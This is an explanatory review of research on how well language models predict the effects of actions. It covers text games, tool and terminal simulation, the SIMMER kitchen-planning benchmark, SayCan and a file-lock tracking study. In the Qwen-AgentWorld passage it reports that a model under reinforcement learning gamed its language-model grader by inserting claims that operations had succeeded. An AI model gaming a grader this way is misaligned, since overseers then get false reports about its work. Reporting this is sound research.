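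The models might look back through the text for the latest instruction about a container instead of updating a stored state. If that instruction was "fill blue", the container holds blue, whatever happened earlier. This would work for every action in Yang's experiment without any of the maps Yang was looking for. It wouldn't be enough for the original beakers, though, because what remains after someone drains one unit depends on how much was there before.

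## Predicting what changes after an action in text games

Researchers can test a model's predictions more directly than by reading its activations. They can give it a state and an action, have it write out what comes next, and compare the answer with the real result. Text games suit this test because a program holds the whole state of the game and updates it after every command, so there is always a right answer.

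### GPT-4 and the running tap

Wang, Todd and colleagues (2024), in *Can Language Models Serve as Text-Based World Simulators?*, built a test called ByteSized32-State-Prediction from 31 small games about things like bath water, mixing paint and taking photographs. They followed a winning run of each game and tried every valid action at each step, which gave them 76,369 transitions. They tested GPT-4 on 2,954 of these.

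The state of a game is a list of about ten objects, each with its properties and its location. GPT-4 received this list, an action and usually the rules of the game in English. It had to write either the whole updated list or only the changes.

Wang and colleagues split the transition function into two steps:

s₁ = F_act(s₀, action)

s₂ = F_env(s₁)

F_act gives the direct effects and F_env the indirect ones. Their example is also a tap over a cup, where the tap is on in s₁ but the cup has water in it only in s₂. GPT-4 predicted each step separately, starting from the correct state, and then both steps at once. These are its scores on transitions that changed something, when it wrote out the whole list:

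| Rules in the prompt | Direct effects | Indirect effects | Both at once |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written by a person | 77.1% | 38.6% | 59.9% |
| Written by GPT-4 | 76.1% | 44.1% | 59.0% |
| None | 70.8% | 24.4% | 54.1% |

The last column isn't the product of the other two, because an action can have a direct effect without causing an indirect one. GPT-4's best score on indirect effects in any version of the test was 49.7%, when it was given the rules written by GPT-4 and listed only the changes.

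Without rules, GPT-4 had to rely on its training. It still predicted 70.8% of direct effects correctly, so it must have learned most of what these verbs do. Its score of 24.4% on indirect effects is harder to interpret because the games contain arbitrary details, such as how many degrees a pan on the stove gains each turn, that nobody could guess from knowing about stoves. But even with the rules, GPT-4 got at least half of the indirect effects wrong. Its errors were concentrated in properties that required arithmetic, such as temperature, or common sense or science, such as a camera's focus.

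When GPT-4 had to do both steps at once, it also left indirectly affected properties at their old values more often, even in cases it got right when asked about indirect effects alone.

GPT-4 did much better when nothing should have changed. In those cases, its accuracy on the indirect step reached 93.8% when it only had to list changes, but a program that always answered "no changes" would have scored 100%.

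Wang and colleagues also compared GPT-4 with four of the paper's authors, who got 80% right while GPT-4 got 49%. The comparison used the five games on which GPT-4 had done worst at direct effects, and the researchers chose the transitions so that GPT-4 would get about half of them right. The 49% is therefore mostly a result of the design. The comparison shows that people who know the games can make many of the predictions that GPT-4 got wrong, but not how large the gap is on a typical transition. The paper is inconsistent about whether the four authors predicted only the direct effects or the whole transition.

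### Ten steps at 59.9%

An agent that plans ahead needs several predictions in a row, each starting from the last. If a model predicts each step correctly with probability p, and its errors are independent, then the probability that it gets n steps right is pⁿ. Wang and colleagues calculate this for ten steps at GPT-4's best overall score:

0.599¹⁰ ≈ 0.006

So only about 0.6% of ten-step predictions would be free of errors.

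The assumption of independence matters a lot. If GPT-4 were always right in 60% of the games and always wrong in the other 40%, its score per step would be nearly the same, but 60% of its ten-step predictions would be perfect. The real figure is probably between 60% and the figure that assumes independence, because GPT-4 was much less accurate on some games and properties than on others.

The calculation also treats all errors as equally bad. If a model gets the temperature of a bath wrong, it will carry the mistake into every later temperature. If it wrongly predicts that a tap is on, the mistake disappears as soon as someone turns the tap off. A plan can still work if the mistake concerns an object it never uses. A better test of how much errors accumulate is to let an agent act on a series of predictions and see whether its plan works in the real game.

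### Exact wording in five environments

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *From Word to World* with newer models and a wider range of environments. ALFWorld is a simulated home where the agent does chores, such as putting a pillow on an armchair. In SciWorld it does simple experiments, such as measuring the melting point of tin, and in TextWorld it finds its way through rooms with keys and locked doors. WebShop is an imitation online shop. StableToolBench consists of single requests to web services, such as looking up bank codes.

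Before testing whole plans, Li and colleagues tested single predictions. A model read the session so far and the next action, then wrote the environment's reply and whether the task was now complete. They scored this by exact match, which means that the prediction counted as correct only if it was identical to the real reply. They gave general-purpose models either no examples or three, and they fine-tuned two small open models on recorded sessions. The percentages of exact matches included these:

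| | ALFWorld | SciWorld | TextWorld | WebShop | StableToolBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5, no examples | 35.1 | 13.1 | 9.2 | 46.1 | 0 |
| GPT-5, three examples | 67.1 | 49.4 | 44.3 | 65.9 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, no examples | 64.7 | 56.8 | 17.7 | 58.8 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, three examples | 77.0 | 73.1 | 49.1 | 56.7 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 99.9 | 98.6 | 70.6 | 79.1 | 48.9 |

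Three examples raised GPT-5's score on SciWorld from 13% to 49%. Three examples can't teach a model much about heat or electricity, so GPT-5 probably knew many of the effects already and learned from the examples how the game's replies are worded. When an agent opens a door in SciWorld, the game prints "The door is now open." A model that writes "You open the door" has predicted the right effect but scores nothing. The importance of wording could also explain why GPT-5 without examples did much worse than GPT-4o-mini, an older and much smaller model that scored 41% and is unlikely to have known more science. The examples may also have taught GPT-5 some of the game's rules, such as that an agent can't walk through a closed door, so wording may not explain the whole gain.

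TextWorld is worse in this respect because it describes things in randomly chosen, often jokey phrases, which a model can't predict from knowledge of the things themselves. For example, when an agent examined a wooden door, the game's reply began "it is what it is, a wooden door", while the fine-tuned model wrote that the door looked well-built.

Counting shared words instead has the opposite fault, because a wrong reply can still score well. For StableToolBench, Li and colleagues also calculated an F1 score for the words in the predicted and real replies, and the fine-tuned Qwen model scored 79.2%. In one of their examples, the request was for the codes of Japanese banks. The model returned a list with the right country and layout, but the banks were made up, with codes like 01234567. The list shares many words with the real reply but would be useless for transferring money. *Beyond State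 Consistency* (2026) points out that neither kind of score guarantees that an agent would make the same decision after reading the prediction as after reading the real reply.

Fine-tuning raised the small model's accuracy to nearly 100% in the simulated home and laboratory. Part of this is easier than it sounds, because the prompt in those two environments included the full starting state. For one ALFWorld kitchen, for instance, the prompt included the fact that opening cabinet 3 would reveal a mug. To predict the result of opening it, the model could mostly copy that line, but it also had to track whether anyone had moved the mug. It evidently did, since it was almost never wrong. Agents also succeeded about as often inside the model as in the real environment when Li and colleagues changed the layout or used room types absent from the training data, so the model hadn't just memorised particular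 homes.

The fine-tuning data were also text, but unusual in that they recorded the result of every action. Li and colleagues collected 40,000 such sessions for each of the three games, and scores leveled off at about 20,000. On StableToolBench, scores were still rising at 160,000 examples. Opening a cabinet has a limited number of possible results, whereas every web service has its own data and its own way of responding.

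### Plans that carry over

To test whether errors accumulate, Li and colleagues had agents play with the fine-tuned model in place of the environment, so the agents saw only predicted replies. They then replayed the same actions in the real environment. The table compares the success rate of these replayed actions with the agents' success rate when they played in the real environment from the start, both averaged over seven agents.

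| | Played in the real environment | Played in the model, then replayed | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 59.2% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 41.1% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 91.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 20.1% | 0.67 |

The fine-tuned model matched the real reply in TextWorld only 70.6% of the time. At that rate, the compounding formula implies that only about 3% of ten-step runs should be free of errors, yet more than 90% of the plans worked. Most of the mismatches must have been harmless, like the one about the door. An agent can also succeed in TextWorld without learning much from the replies, because the instructions can list the steps in order (open the trunk, take the key, unlock the door).

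WebShop had the lowest ratio because the model had to invent search results without information about what the shop stocked. With GPT-4o as the agent, the ratio was only 0.56, but it rose to nearly 1 when Li and colleagues started each run with real search results. So the model predicted the effects of an agent's clicks well enough when it had information about the shop's products.

Predictions were also less reliable for weaker agents. The training sessions came from GPT-4o, and GPT-4o-mini's plans carried over less well in three of the four environments, probably because it took more pointless actions that GPT-4o seldom took. A similar gap appeared between the taxi models trained on sensible routes and those trained on random ones. In a smaller SciWorld experiment, Li and colleagues replaced some of GPT-4o's sessions with ones from three other agents, and GPT-4o-mini's ratio rose from 0.49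 to 0.81. However, GPT-4o-mini succeeded at so few tasks that this increase is based on a handful of cases.

### Checking before buying

In WebShop, buying something ends the task, and the agent can't return the goods. Li and colleagues therefore had the fine-tuned model predict the outcome whenever an agent was about to buy. If the model predicted success, the agent made the purchase. Otherwise, it kept shopping.

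Every agent did at least slightly better with this check. With up to 10 checks per task, GPT-4o's success rate rose from 29.4% to 34.9%. GPT-4-turbo gained the most, rising from 17.7% to 33.3% with up to 2 checks, but it reached only 25.6% with up to 50. Li and colleagues think repeated checking changes the agent's behavior by changing the session record it reads. The strongest agents gained less. GPT-5 went from 51.0% to 53.8% at best, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 61.0% to 65.0%. With 200 test tasks, chance alone could produce differences of that size.

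This is encouraging for irreversible actions, but the model had trained on sessions labelled as successes or failures, so it had learned only to judge whether the item in the basket matched the request. That is useful for stopping someone from ordering the wrong pyjamas, but it is a different ability from predicting an action's effects, such as that deleting a record from one database table will also delete records from another.

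Li and colleagues also fine-tuned agents on 1,000 successful sessions that the model simulated, and these agents did about as well as agents fine-tuned on 1,000 real ones. They report a further gain of 15% on SciWorld from training an agent to predict the environment's replies before starting reinforcement learning.

### Terminals, web pages and tool calls

Commercial agents work with files, websites and company software more than with household objects. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained two models, the larger with 397 billion parameters, to predict what such systems return. The models cover terminals, programming projects, web search, calls to software tools, and text descriptions of phone, browser and desktop screens.

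The training used more than 10 million recorded interactions. It began with ordinary next-token prediction, continued with examples that included written reasoning before the prediction, and ended with reinforcement learning. Zuo and colleagues removed interactions with screens in which nothing had changed, because these would have taught the model to copy the previous screen regardless of the action. In the last stage, another language model graded most of the predictions, and the model being trained learned to seek higher grades by inserting phrases saying that the operation had completed successfully with every field filled in correctly. The researchers countered this partly by adding checks that a program could run.

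To compare models, Zuo and colleagues built AgentWorldBench from 2,170 steps that agents had taken in real systems. GPT-5.2 compared each prediction with the real output and graded it on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps. The predicted contents of a file had to match exactly if the agent had written the file earlier, but the contents of files that existed before the session, and details like the time of day, only had to be plausible. This avoids the main problem with exact match, but a model can get credit for inventing the contents of a file.

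The scores run from 0 to 100 and include partial credit, so they aren't percentages of correct predictions:

| | Tool calls | Search | Terminal | Programming | Web pages | All seven areas |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 68.2 | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 51.0 | 58.7 |
| Same model before this training | 68.3 | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 48.6 | 54.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.1 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 51.8 | 58.3 |
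| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.9 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 54.7 | 56.6 |

The lead over GPT-5.4 is too small to mean much, especially since Qwen-AgentWorld's developers built the benchmark. On a separate set of tests checked by programs, GPT-5.4 came first with 72.9% and Qwen-AgentWorld fourth with 67.1%. The training had a clearer effect, raising the larger model's overall score by 4 points and the smaller model's by almost 9. In another experiment, reinforcement learning on terminal sessions alone also improved predictions for search, programming and tool calls. Zuo and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned something general about how systems respond to actions, though it may also have learned what graders score highly.

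Every model did worst on search, as one would expect if the hard part is knowing what there is to find. In the program-run tests for terminals, GPT-5.4 was right 88.7% of the time about commands that should fail, for example because a file didn't exist. But when the output depended on something that had changed earlier in the session, no model did better than 56.1%. The two sets of tests may not be equally hard, but nearly every model did better on the commands that should fail.

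At its best, Qwen-AgentWorld's written reasoning follows a long chain of indirect effects, none of them stated in the command. One command requested a page from a web server on the same machine and passed the reply to a program that formats data. The model reasoned that the server had never started because software it needed was missing, so the request would get no answer. The formatting program would then receive empty input and stop with a particular error.

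Zuo and colleagues also looked at the predictions agents make without being asked. In terminal tasks, they found the steps where a smaller Qwen model's written reasoning included a prediction of what a command would do. These predictions were correct 69.9% of the time before the model was trained to predict environments and 78.3% afterwards. Neither figure includes steps where the model acted without making a prediction.

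### When one change causes others

*EnvSimBench* (2026) tested whether seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, could predict what an action changes, given the current state, the action and the program code that carries it out. The models correctly reported no changes at least 97% of the time when the action changed nothing, but when it did change something, even the best models got the changes right only 22% to 23% of the time.

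Missing knowledge can't explain this, because the code determined the answer. The models had to apply the code to the state, and the researchers had switched off their written reasoning. A person who had to give the final state of a database without working through the code line by line would probably do badly too. The result is therefore better evidence of what a model can do without written reasoning than of what a current agent could work out step by step.

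*GlobeBench* (October 2026) is the most recent of these tests. It has 1,632 tasks in five domains, in which a model reads everything an agent has done so far and predicts the environment's response to its next action. Fixed checks and a language model then compare the prediction with the result of running the action. Of 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 49.6%. All 20 failed the same 631 tasks (39%).

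Accuracy fell as actions affected more of the environment. When a change had to spread to other objects that depended on the first, the success rate averaged 5.1% across all 20 models, though the best ones may do considerably better. Deleting candy 3 has the same kind of effect, because it also deletes the row that refers to it. Such changes were hard for GPT-4 in 2024 and remain hard for models that are far more capable in other respects.

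### Effects that text leaves out

Language models seem to learn the direct effects of common actions fairly well from text. GPT-4 could predict most of them without being given any rules, and a 7-billion-parameter model learned the effects in two simulated environments almost perfectly from text that recorded the result of every action.

A model may fail to predict an effect even when the prompt describes it. GPT-4 had the rule for filling the cup, and the models in EnvSimBench had the code. A model still has to notice that the rule applies and work out what follows, and models seem to do this less reliably for changes that the action's verb doesn't name. More written reasoning could help, and so could asking about indirect effects separately, since GPT-4 caught some of them only that way.

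Reasoning can't help if the prompt leaves out a fact the effect depends on, such as a shop's stock or a database's delete rule. Li and colleagues put the whole state in the prompt for ALFWorld, but a company's file system is too large for that. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that a fixed description of a large environment may omit what the next transition depends on and include a lot that is irrelevant.

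None of these games can test whether models can predict effects that nobody has described, because a programmer had to describe every effect in the game. A model could get a perfect score in ALFWorld and still be wrong about which corner of a wet mattress slips first. This matters less for software. If nobody has written down what a command does in some unusual situation, a developer can set up the situation, run the command a thousand times on a spare machine, and train a model on the output. Collecting the same amount of data about wet mattresses would require a large number of physical trials.

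## Planning meals in a simulated kitchen

In the text games, researchers gave a model an action and asked what would happen. An agent making dinner has to choose its own actions, and no one prompts it to consider whether one of them will spoil the meal half an hour later.

*SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) tests whether models account for such effects when planning. It uses a simulated kitchen with 77 actions and 262 objects, and 100 recipes from two how-to websites. A model reads a description of the dish and the kitchen, then writes out every action from opening the first cupboard to serving the food. A program then executes the plan and records what goes wrong.

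Lu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of failure. An immediate failure breaks a precondition, for example when the plan says to chop a lettuce that is still in the fridge. A latent failure lets every step run but spoils the outcome later, such as leaving the baking powder out of a cake. Some latent failures are also irreversible, but forgetting to salt a soup is not, because the cook can add the salt at the end.

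### Raw chicken, then salad

Every action in the kitchen has a list of preconditions and effects. For example, the robot can grab an object only if its hands are empty, and afterwards it is holding the object. The program also tracks contamination, which doesn't appear in any of the action definitions that Lu and colleagues print. Raw meat contaminates any surface it touches, and the surface contaminates the next food that touches it.

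Their main example is a robot that slices raw chicken and later uses the same board for a salad. Here is a simplified version:

| Step | Preconditions | Board afterwards | Vegetables afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Slice the raw chicken | Knife in hand, chicken on board: met | contaminated | clean |
| 2. Cook the chicken | Chicken in pan, stove on: met | contaminated | clean |
| 3. Slice the vegetables | Knife in hand, vegetables on board: met | contaminated | contaminated |
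| 4. Put them in a bowl | Vegetables in hand: met | contaminated | contaminated |
| 5. Serve | Food in bowl: met | contaminated | contaminated |

A program that checked only the preconditions would approve this plan. Step 2 makes the chicken safe but leaves the board contaminated, and the board then contaminates the vegetables at step 3.

Whether slicing vegetables on a dirty board at step 3 is a mistake depends on what happens afterward. Boiling the vegetables in a soup would make them safe, so a precondition that the board must be clean would rule out some acceptable plans. The program therefore checks for contamination only once the plan is finished, and counts a failure only if somebody serves food that was contaminated and not cooked afterward. It also checks the stove at the end, because a stove should be on at step 2 but off when the plan is finished.

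Lu and colleagues call the contamination irreversible because washing the board won't clean the vegetables. That's a little too strong, since their own program allows cooking as a remedy, and a cook with more vegetables could throw these away and start again. Once someone has eaten the salad, though, that can't be undone.

### Six models, 100 recipes

These are the percentages of plans with at least one failure of each kind:

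| | Any failure | Immediate | Latent | Irreversible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 87 | 74 | 56 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83 | 66 | 32 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89 | 85 | 29 | 28 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99 | 96 | 48 | 36 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 99 | 99 | 46 | 34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100 | 99 | 52 | 45 |

The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, wrote only 17 plans without a failure. Its latent failure rate was 32% and Claude's was 29%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 100 recipes. GPT-5.4's rate of 56% was clearly worse than either.

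GPT-5.4 and Claude also failed in different ways. About half of GPT-5.4's latent failures were reversible, such as leaving the stove on. Nearly all of Claude's were irreversible, and they were concentrated in fewer plans, with between three and four per affected plan. This concentration could arise because the program counts each contaminated ingredient as a separate failure, so one dirty cutting board can produce several.

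Lu and colleagues sorted the latent failures by cause and found that the most common was contamination spread by contact. Other plans left out steps that recipes rarely mention because cooks take them for granted, or ended with the oven still on or the fridge open. The models may not have learned these steps from text, or they may have learned them but written plans the way people write recipes.

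### Reminding a model of what it knows

Lu and colleagues tried two ways of reducing the failures. In self-critique, the model writes a plan and then receives it back with a checklist, which asks, for example, whether hands are washed after touching raw meat and whether the heat is off at the end. The model then writes a corrected plan. The other method, which they call counterfactual foresight simulation, has the model do the following before each action:

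1. Work out the current state, such as what the robot is holding and which appliances are on.
2. Check the action's preconditions.
3. Predict what the action will change.
4. Look for hazards, such as using one board for raw meat and vegetables without cleaning it.
5. Revise the action if any check fails.

The prompt also tells the model to check that everything is in a safe state at the end. Here is how the two methods affected latent failures:

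| | Original prompt | Self-critique | Simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4, failures per plan | 1.11 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4, plans affected | 56% | 14% | 17% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, failures per plan | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, plans affected | 32% | 29% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, failures per plan | 1.06 | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, plans affected | 29% | 16% | 20% |

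The paper's headline result is that simulation cut latent failures by up to 72%, from 1.06 to 0.30 per plan for Claude. The share of Claude's plans with a latent failure fell much less, from 29% to 20%, and self-critique did better on both measures. Simulation's advantage was clearer for immediate failures, which fell from 2.64 to 0.54 per plan for Claude, compared with 1.90 after self-critique.

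It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the simulation prompt, because Lu and colleagues raised GPT-5.4's reasoning setting from low to high and switched on Claude's extended reasoning for those runs. Those two models improved most, with 69% and 72% fewer latent failures. The other four kept their original settings and improved by 16% to 26%. More capable models may make better use of the prompt, but the extra written reasoning could have helped too. The results for GPT-5.4 are also inconsistent. Its drop in latent failures per plan is 0.77 when calculated from the main table but 0.58 in the appendix, for the same 100 recipes, though either would be a large improvement.

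Another experiment on GPT-5.4 tested the parts of the prompt separately. Telling the model only to track the state cut immediate failures from 1.75 to 0.69 per plan but left latent ones at 1.13. Telling it only to check for hazards halved latent failures, to 0.55, and hardly changed immediate ones. So tracking the state was not enough to reduce contamination, and GPT-5.4 also had to be told to check for hazards.

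This suggests that the models had relevant knowledge that they didn't apply in their original plans, since the reminders are short and don't explain how bacteria spread. In one of GPT-5.4's original plans, the robot handles raw bacon, touches bread with unwashed hands, and leaves the stove on. With the simulation prompt, GPT-5.4 had the robot handle the bread and parmesan before the bacon, and turn off the stove. The prompt mentioned washing hands and cleaning boards but didn't suggest changing the order of the ingredients. GPT-5.4 must have known enough about contamination to find that solution itself, though this is one example that Lu and colleagues chose to print.

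However, the prompts name the hazards that the program checks for, so a model that had never connected raw chicken with a dirty board could learn the connection from the prompt. It's hard to believe that a frontier model in 2026 wouldn't already know it, but the experiment can't rule this out for the smaller models. A better test would have a model identify a hazard that the prompt doesn't name, and separately have it act in the same scene. *SafetyALFRED*, a 2026 benchmark, pairs tasks in this way. In one task, a model answers questions about whether a scene contains a safety hazard, and in the other, an agent must deal with hazards while pursuing another goal.

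### Two hands and an unwashed egg

The high percentages of immediate failures are weaker evidence about cooking knowledge than they seem. Fetching a bowl takes four lines of a plan: walk to the cabinet, open it, grab the bowl and put it on the counter. The recipes involve about 27 different actions on average, so there are many chances to leave out a line. The robot can also hold only one object at a time. The most common immediate failures came from breaking physical limits like this one, for example by grabbing an egg while holding a bowl, which people routinely do with two hands.

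The prompt states the one-object rule, so these are real errors in planning for this robot, but a model that knows how to cook an egg could still make them. Showing GPT-5.4 a few examples raised its share of plans without failures from 13% to 32%, which suggests that part of the difficulty was learning what a good plan looks like in this task. Lu and colleagues don't report how well people would do under the same rules.

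The models also wrote their plans without seeing any results. A real agent that tried to take something out of a closed cupboard would find out at once and open the door. Lu and colleagues therefore tested GPT-5.4 with two older methods, ReAct and Inner Monologue, that show a model the updated state after every step:

| GPT-5.4 | Immediate failures per plan | Latent failures per plan | Plans without failures |
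| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole plan in advance | 1.75 | 1.11 | 13% |
| Inner Monologue | 0.28 | 1.91 | 15% |
| ReAct | 0.06 | 1.98 | 10% |

Feedback nearly eliminated the immediate failures, so the original method overstates how often they would ruin a meal. But latent failures became more common. Lu and colleagues explain that the feedback doesn't reveal latent failures, and that the extra actions a model takes to correct its mistakes create more chances for them.

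Feedback can still help when the problem is visible. In *Robotouille*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Yean and colleagues used another simulated kitchen and found that agents reached their goals more often when they could use feedback. An agent can retry a step if feedback shows that it failed.

According to the published pseudocode, when an action's precondition is broken, SIMMER's program records an immediate failure and then carries out the action anyway. This keeps one early mistake from ruining the rest of the plan, but it also means that some latent failures occur in meals that could never have got that far. For example, a robot that couldn't pick up the chicken because its hand was full would never put the chicken on the board.

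GPT-5.4 helped write the rules. It extracted the actions and objects from the recipes and drafted most of the definitions, using two human-annotated recipes as examples, and Lu and colleagues corrected its drafts. This doesn't seem to have given GPT-5.4 much of an advantage, since it had more plans with latent failures than any other model.

At least one rule is questionable. Eggs start out dirty in the simulated kitchen, and Lu and colleagues treat failing to wash the shell before cracking it as a food-safety error. But *How We Store Our Eggs*, an advice page from the US Department of Agriculture's Agricultural Research Service, says people shouldn't wash eggs at home because the water can draw bacteria in through the shell. The same agency's *EGG Safety* recommends a dry cloth for eggs that need cleaning. A model that followed this advice would lose marks. Lu and colleagues don't report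 how many failures came from eggs, and the rule about raw chicken and salad is much harder to dispute.

A more serious limitation is that the published checks cover contamination, undercooked food, unwashed food and appliances left on, but not whether the plan makes the right dish. A cautious model could avoid failures by planning simpler dishes. In *IS-Bench* (2025), a separate test of household agents that take images as input, asking models to reason about safety improved safety by 9.3% on average but reduced task success by 9.4%.

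### SayCan and what the robot can do

Robotics researchers worked on the problem of immediate failures several years earlier. A language model that is asked to help with a spilled drink may suggest a vacuum cleaner, which is no use to a robot that doesn't have one. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, dealt with this by letting the model choose only from skills that the robot had learned, such as "find a sponge" or "pick up the sponge". Their system, SayCan, gave each skill a score:

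score = P(skill is a useful next step | instruction, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, supplied the first probability. The second came from a value function, a network that used the robot's camera image to estimate whether a skill would work at that moment. The network learned from the robot's attempts, mainly in simulation, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Ahn and colleagues call its estimate an affordance.

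Suppose someone has spilled a drink and the sponge is out of sight. These numbers are invented:

| Skill | Useful | Will succeed | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up the sponge | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Find a sponge | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Pick up the can | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.08 |

PaLM alone would choose to pick up a sponge that isn't there, whereas SayCan looks for one first. Once the robot is standing in front of the sponge, the estimate for picking it up might rise to 0.80. PaLM's list of completed steps now includes "find a sponge", so PaLM might rate picking the sponge up at 0.70. Multiplying the two gives a score of 0.56, and the robot picks up the sponge. The process repeats until the highest-scoring option is "done".

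Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions. In a mock kitchen, it planned 84% correctly and the robot carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Without the value function, SayCan planned 67% correctly in the mock kitchen. The largest difference was on 11 instructions that depended on the current state, such as putting a Coke on the counter when the robot might already be holding it. SayCan planned 7 of these correctly with the value function and 2 without it.

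SayCan's value function is in effect a learned check on preconditions, so it has the same limitation as the list for the chicken. A robot can slice vegetables just as well on a contaminated board as on a clean one, so the estimated chance of success would be high for both. Only PaLM's scoring of which actions were useful could keep the robot from using the dirty board.

*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes a Google DeepMind system whose planning model gives instructions in ordinary language rather than scoring a fixed list of skills. The planner uses images of the scene to break the task into steps and determine when each step is finished. A second model turns each instruction and the camera images into movements. Both models learned from images as well as text, and the second also trained on robot data.

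The team tested this arrangement on eight long tasks, such as packing a suitcase, and traced each failed subtask to its cause. With the general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the planner, 44.5% of subtasks failed, including 25.5% because of a wrong plan or instruction. With a version of Gemini the team had further trained to reason about physical scenes, total failures fell to 22% and planning failures to 9%. Most of the improvement came from better planning, since movement failures fell only from 13% to 9%.

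*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the planner could also correct itself when a step failed. A new safety benchmark measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions, asks for help when it is unsure, and predicts whether a task is possible, a prediction SayCan made with its value function. Google DeepMind's page on a later version, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, describes the same division between a planner and a model that moves the robot. A planner that watches through a camera can notice a dropped sponge and tell the robot to pick it up again, but it can't see bacteria on a cutting board, so it would have to remember that the chicken had been on the board.

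## Moving files whose locks change

An agent may also have to work out some properties of computer files from earlier events. A directory listing, for example, can show a file's name but not whether the file is locked. In *Computation, Not Memory*, Mouseli and Moayedi (2026) tested whether two small language models could keep track of locks while tidying a folder, and whether writing out their reasoning first helped.

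The agent has to move every unlocked log file from one folder to an archive, never touch a locked file, and leave a separate report locked at the end. It has eight turns and gives one command per turn. At the start it reads which files are locked. After its second, fourth and sixth commands, a background job toggles the lock on a random file, locking it if it was unlocked and unlocking it if it was locked. The agent reads which file the job toggled, but not whether that file is now locked.

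Here is an invented episode. The log files alpha and gamma start locked, while the log file beta and the report start unlocked.

| Turn | Command | What the agent reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | List the folder | alpha, beta, gamma, report |
| 2 | Lock the report | ok; the job toggled alpha |
| 3 | Move beta | moved to the archive |
| 4 | Check gamma | locked; the job toggled alpha |
| 5 | List the folder | alpha, gamma, report |
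| 6 | Check the report | locked; the job toggled gamma |
| 7 | ? | |

To find the right command for turn 7, write 1 for locked and 0 for unlocked. If the last value the agent read for a file was v, and the job has toggled the file n times since, then

lock now = (v + n) mod 2

where "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by 2. For alpha this is (1 + 2) mod 2 = 1, so alpha is locked. For gamma it is (1 + 1) mod 2 = 0, so gamma is unlocked and the agent should move it. An agent that relied on the last value it read would leave gamma behind. An agent that remembered only one of alpha's two toggles would try to move alpha.

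The system blocks attempts to move or delete a locked file, so a mistake wastes a turn but loses no data. Mouseli and Moayedi still count the attempt as a violation. Their violation rate is the share of attempts to move or delete files in the folder that targeted a locked file.

### Reasoning before each command

The two models were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, which have about 8 and 9 billion parameters. Users can switch their written reasoning on or off without changing the model, so differences in training can't explain the results. All commands and their results stayed in the prompt throughout. When reasoning was on, Mouseli and Moayedi also varied how much of the model's own earlier writing stayed there. These are the violation rates:

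| | No reasoning | Reasoning, earlier writing removed | Reasoning, short notes kept | Reasoning, all writing kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 22.8% | 1.9% | 2.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 15.2% | 4.8% | 3.7% | 3.4% |

Most of the benefit came from reasoning at the moment of acting. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning lowered the violation rate by 20.9 percentage points even when the program deleted it before the next turn. Keeping it lowered the rate by only another 0.5 points. The models didn't avoid violations by doing nothing. Qwen3-8B completed the whole task in about 75% of episodes with reasoning and 44% without.

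Written reasoning did more than help the models keep track of toggles. Without it, Qwen3-8B committed 112 violations on log files. In 106 of them, the last lock value in the prompt was "locked" and the job had not toggled the file since, so the model only had to apply a fact it had already read. With written reasoning, it almost always did so.

None of these violations came before the first toggle, so the announcements may have disrupted the model's use of facts that hadn't changed. Mouseli and Moayedi didn't test this.

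Reasoning also lowered the violation rate in other Qwen3 models with between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. In episodes of sixteen turns, Qwen3-8B's rate was 28.5% without reasoning and 4.6% with it, or 1.7% if all earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Keeping the earlier reasoning helped more in these episodes, perhaps because the model had more events to combine.

The base version of Qwen3-8B, from before the developers trained it to reason in chats, did worse. Its violation rate was about 32% both without reasoning and with reasoning that the program deleted after each turn. With the reasoning deleted, its history showed only commands, and it mostly imitated that pattern and wrote almost no reasoning. Its violation rate fell to 18.9% when earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt.

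### Notes that go out of date

Across 400 saved decisions, keeping short notes from earlier turns reduced violations by models that weren't reasoning, from 21 to 6 for Qwen3-8B and from 39 to 4 for Qwen3.5-9B. But a note records the state at the time of writing, so a later toggle can make it wrong.

To test this, Mouseli and Moayedi found 75 points for each model at which a note correctly said that a file was unlocked. They continued each history in two ways. In one, nothing happened to the file. In the other, the job toggled it, so it was now locked. The table shows how many times out of 75 the model then tried to move the file:

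| | Note still correct | File now locked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, no reasoning | 36 | 31 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning | 52 | 21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, no reasoning | 33 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, reasoning | 40 | 1 |

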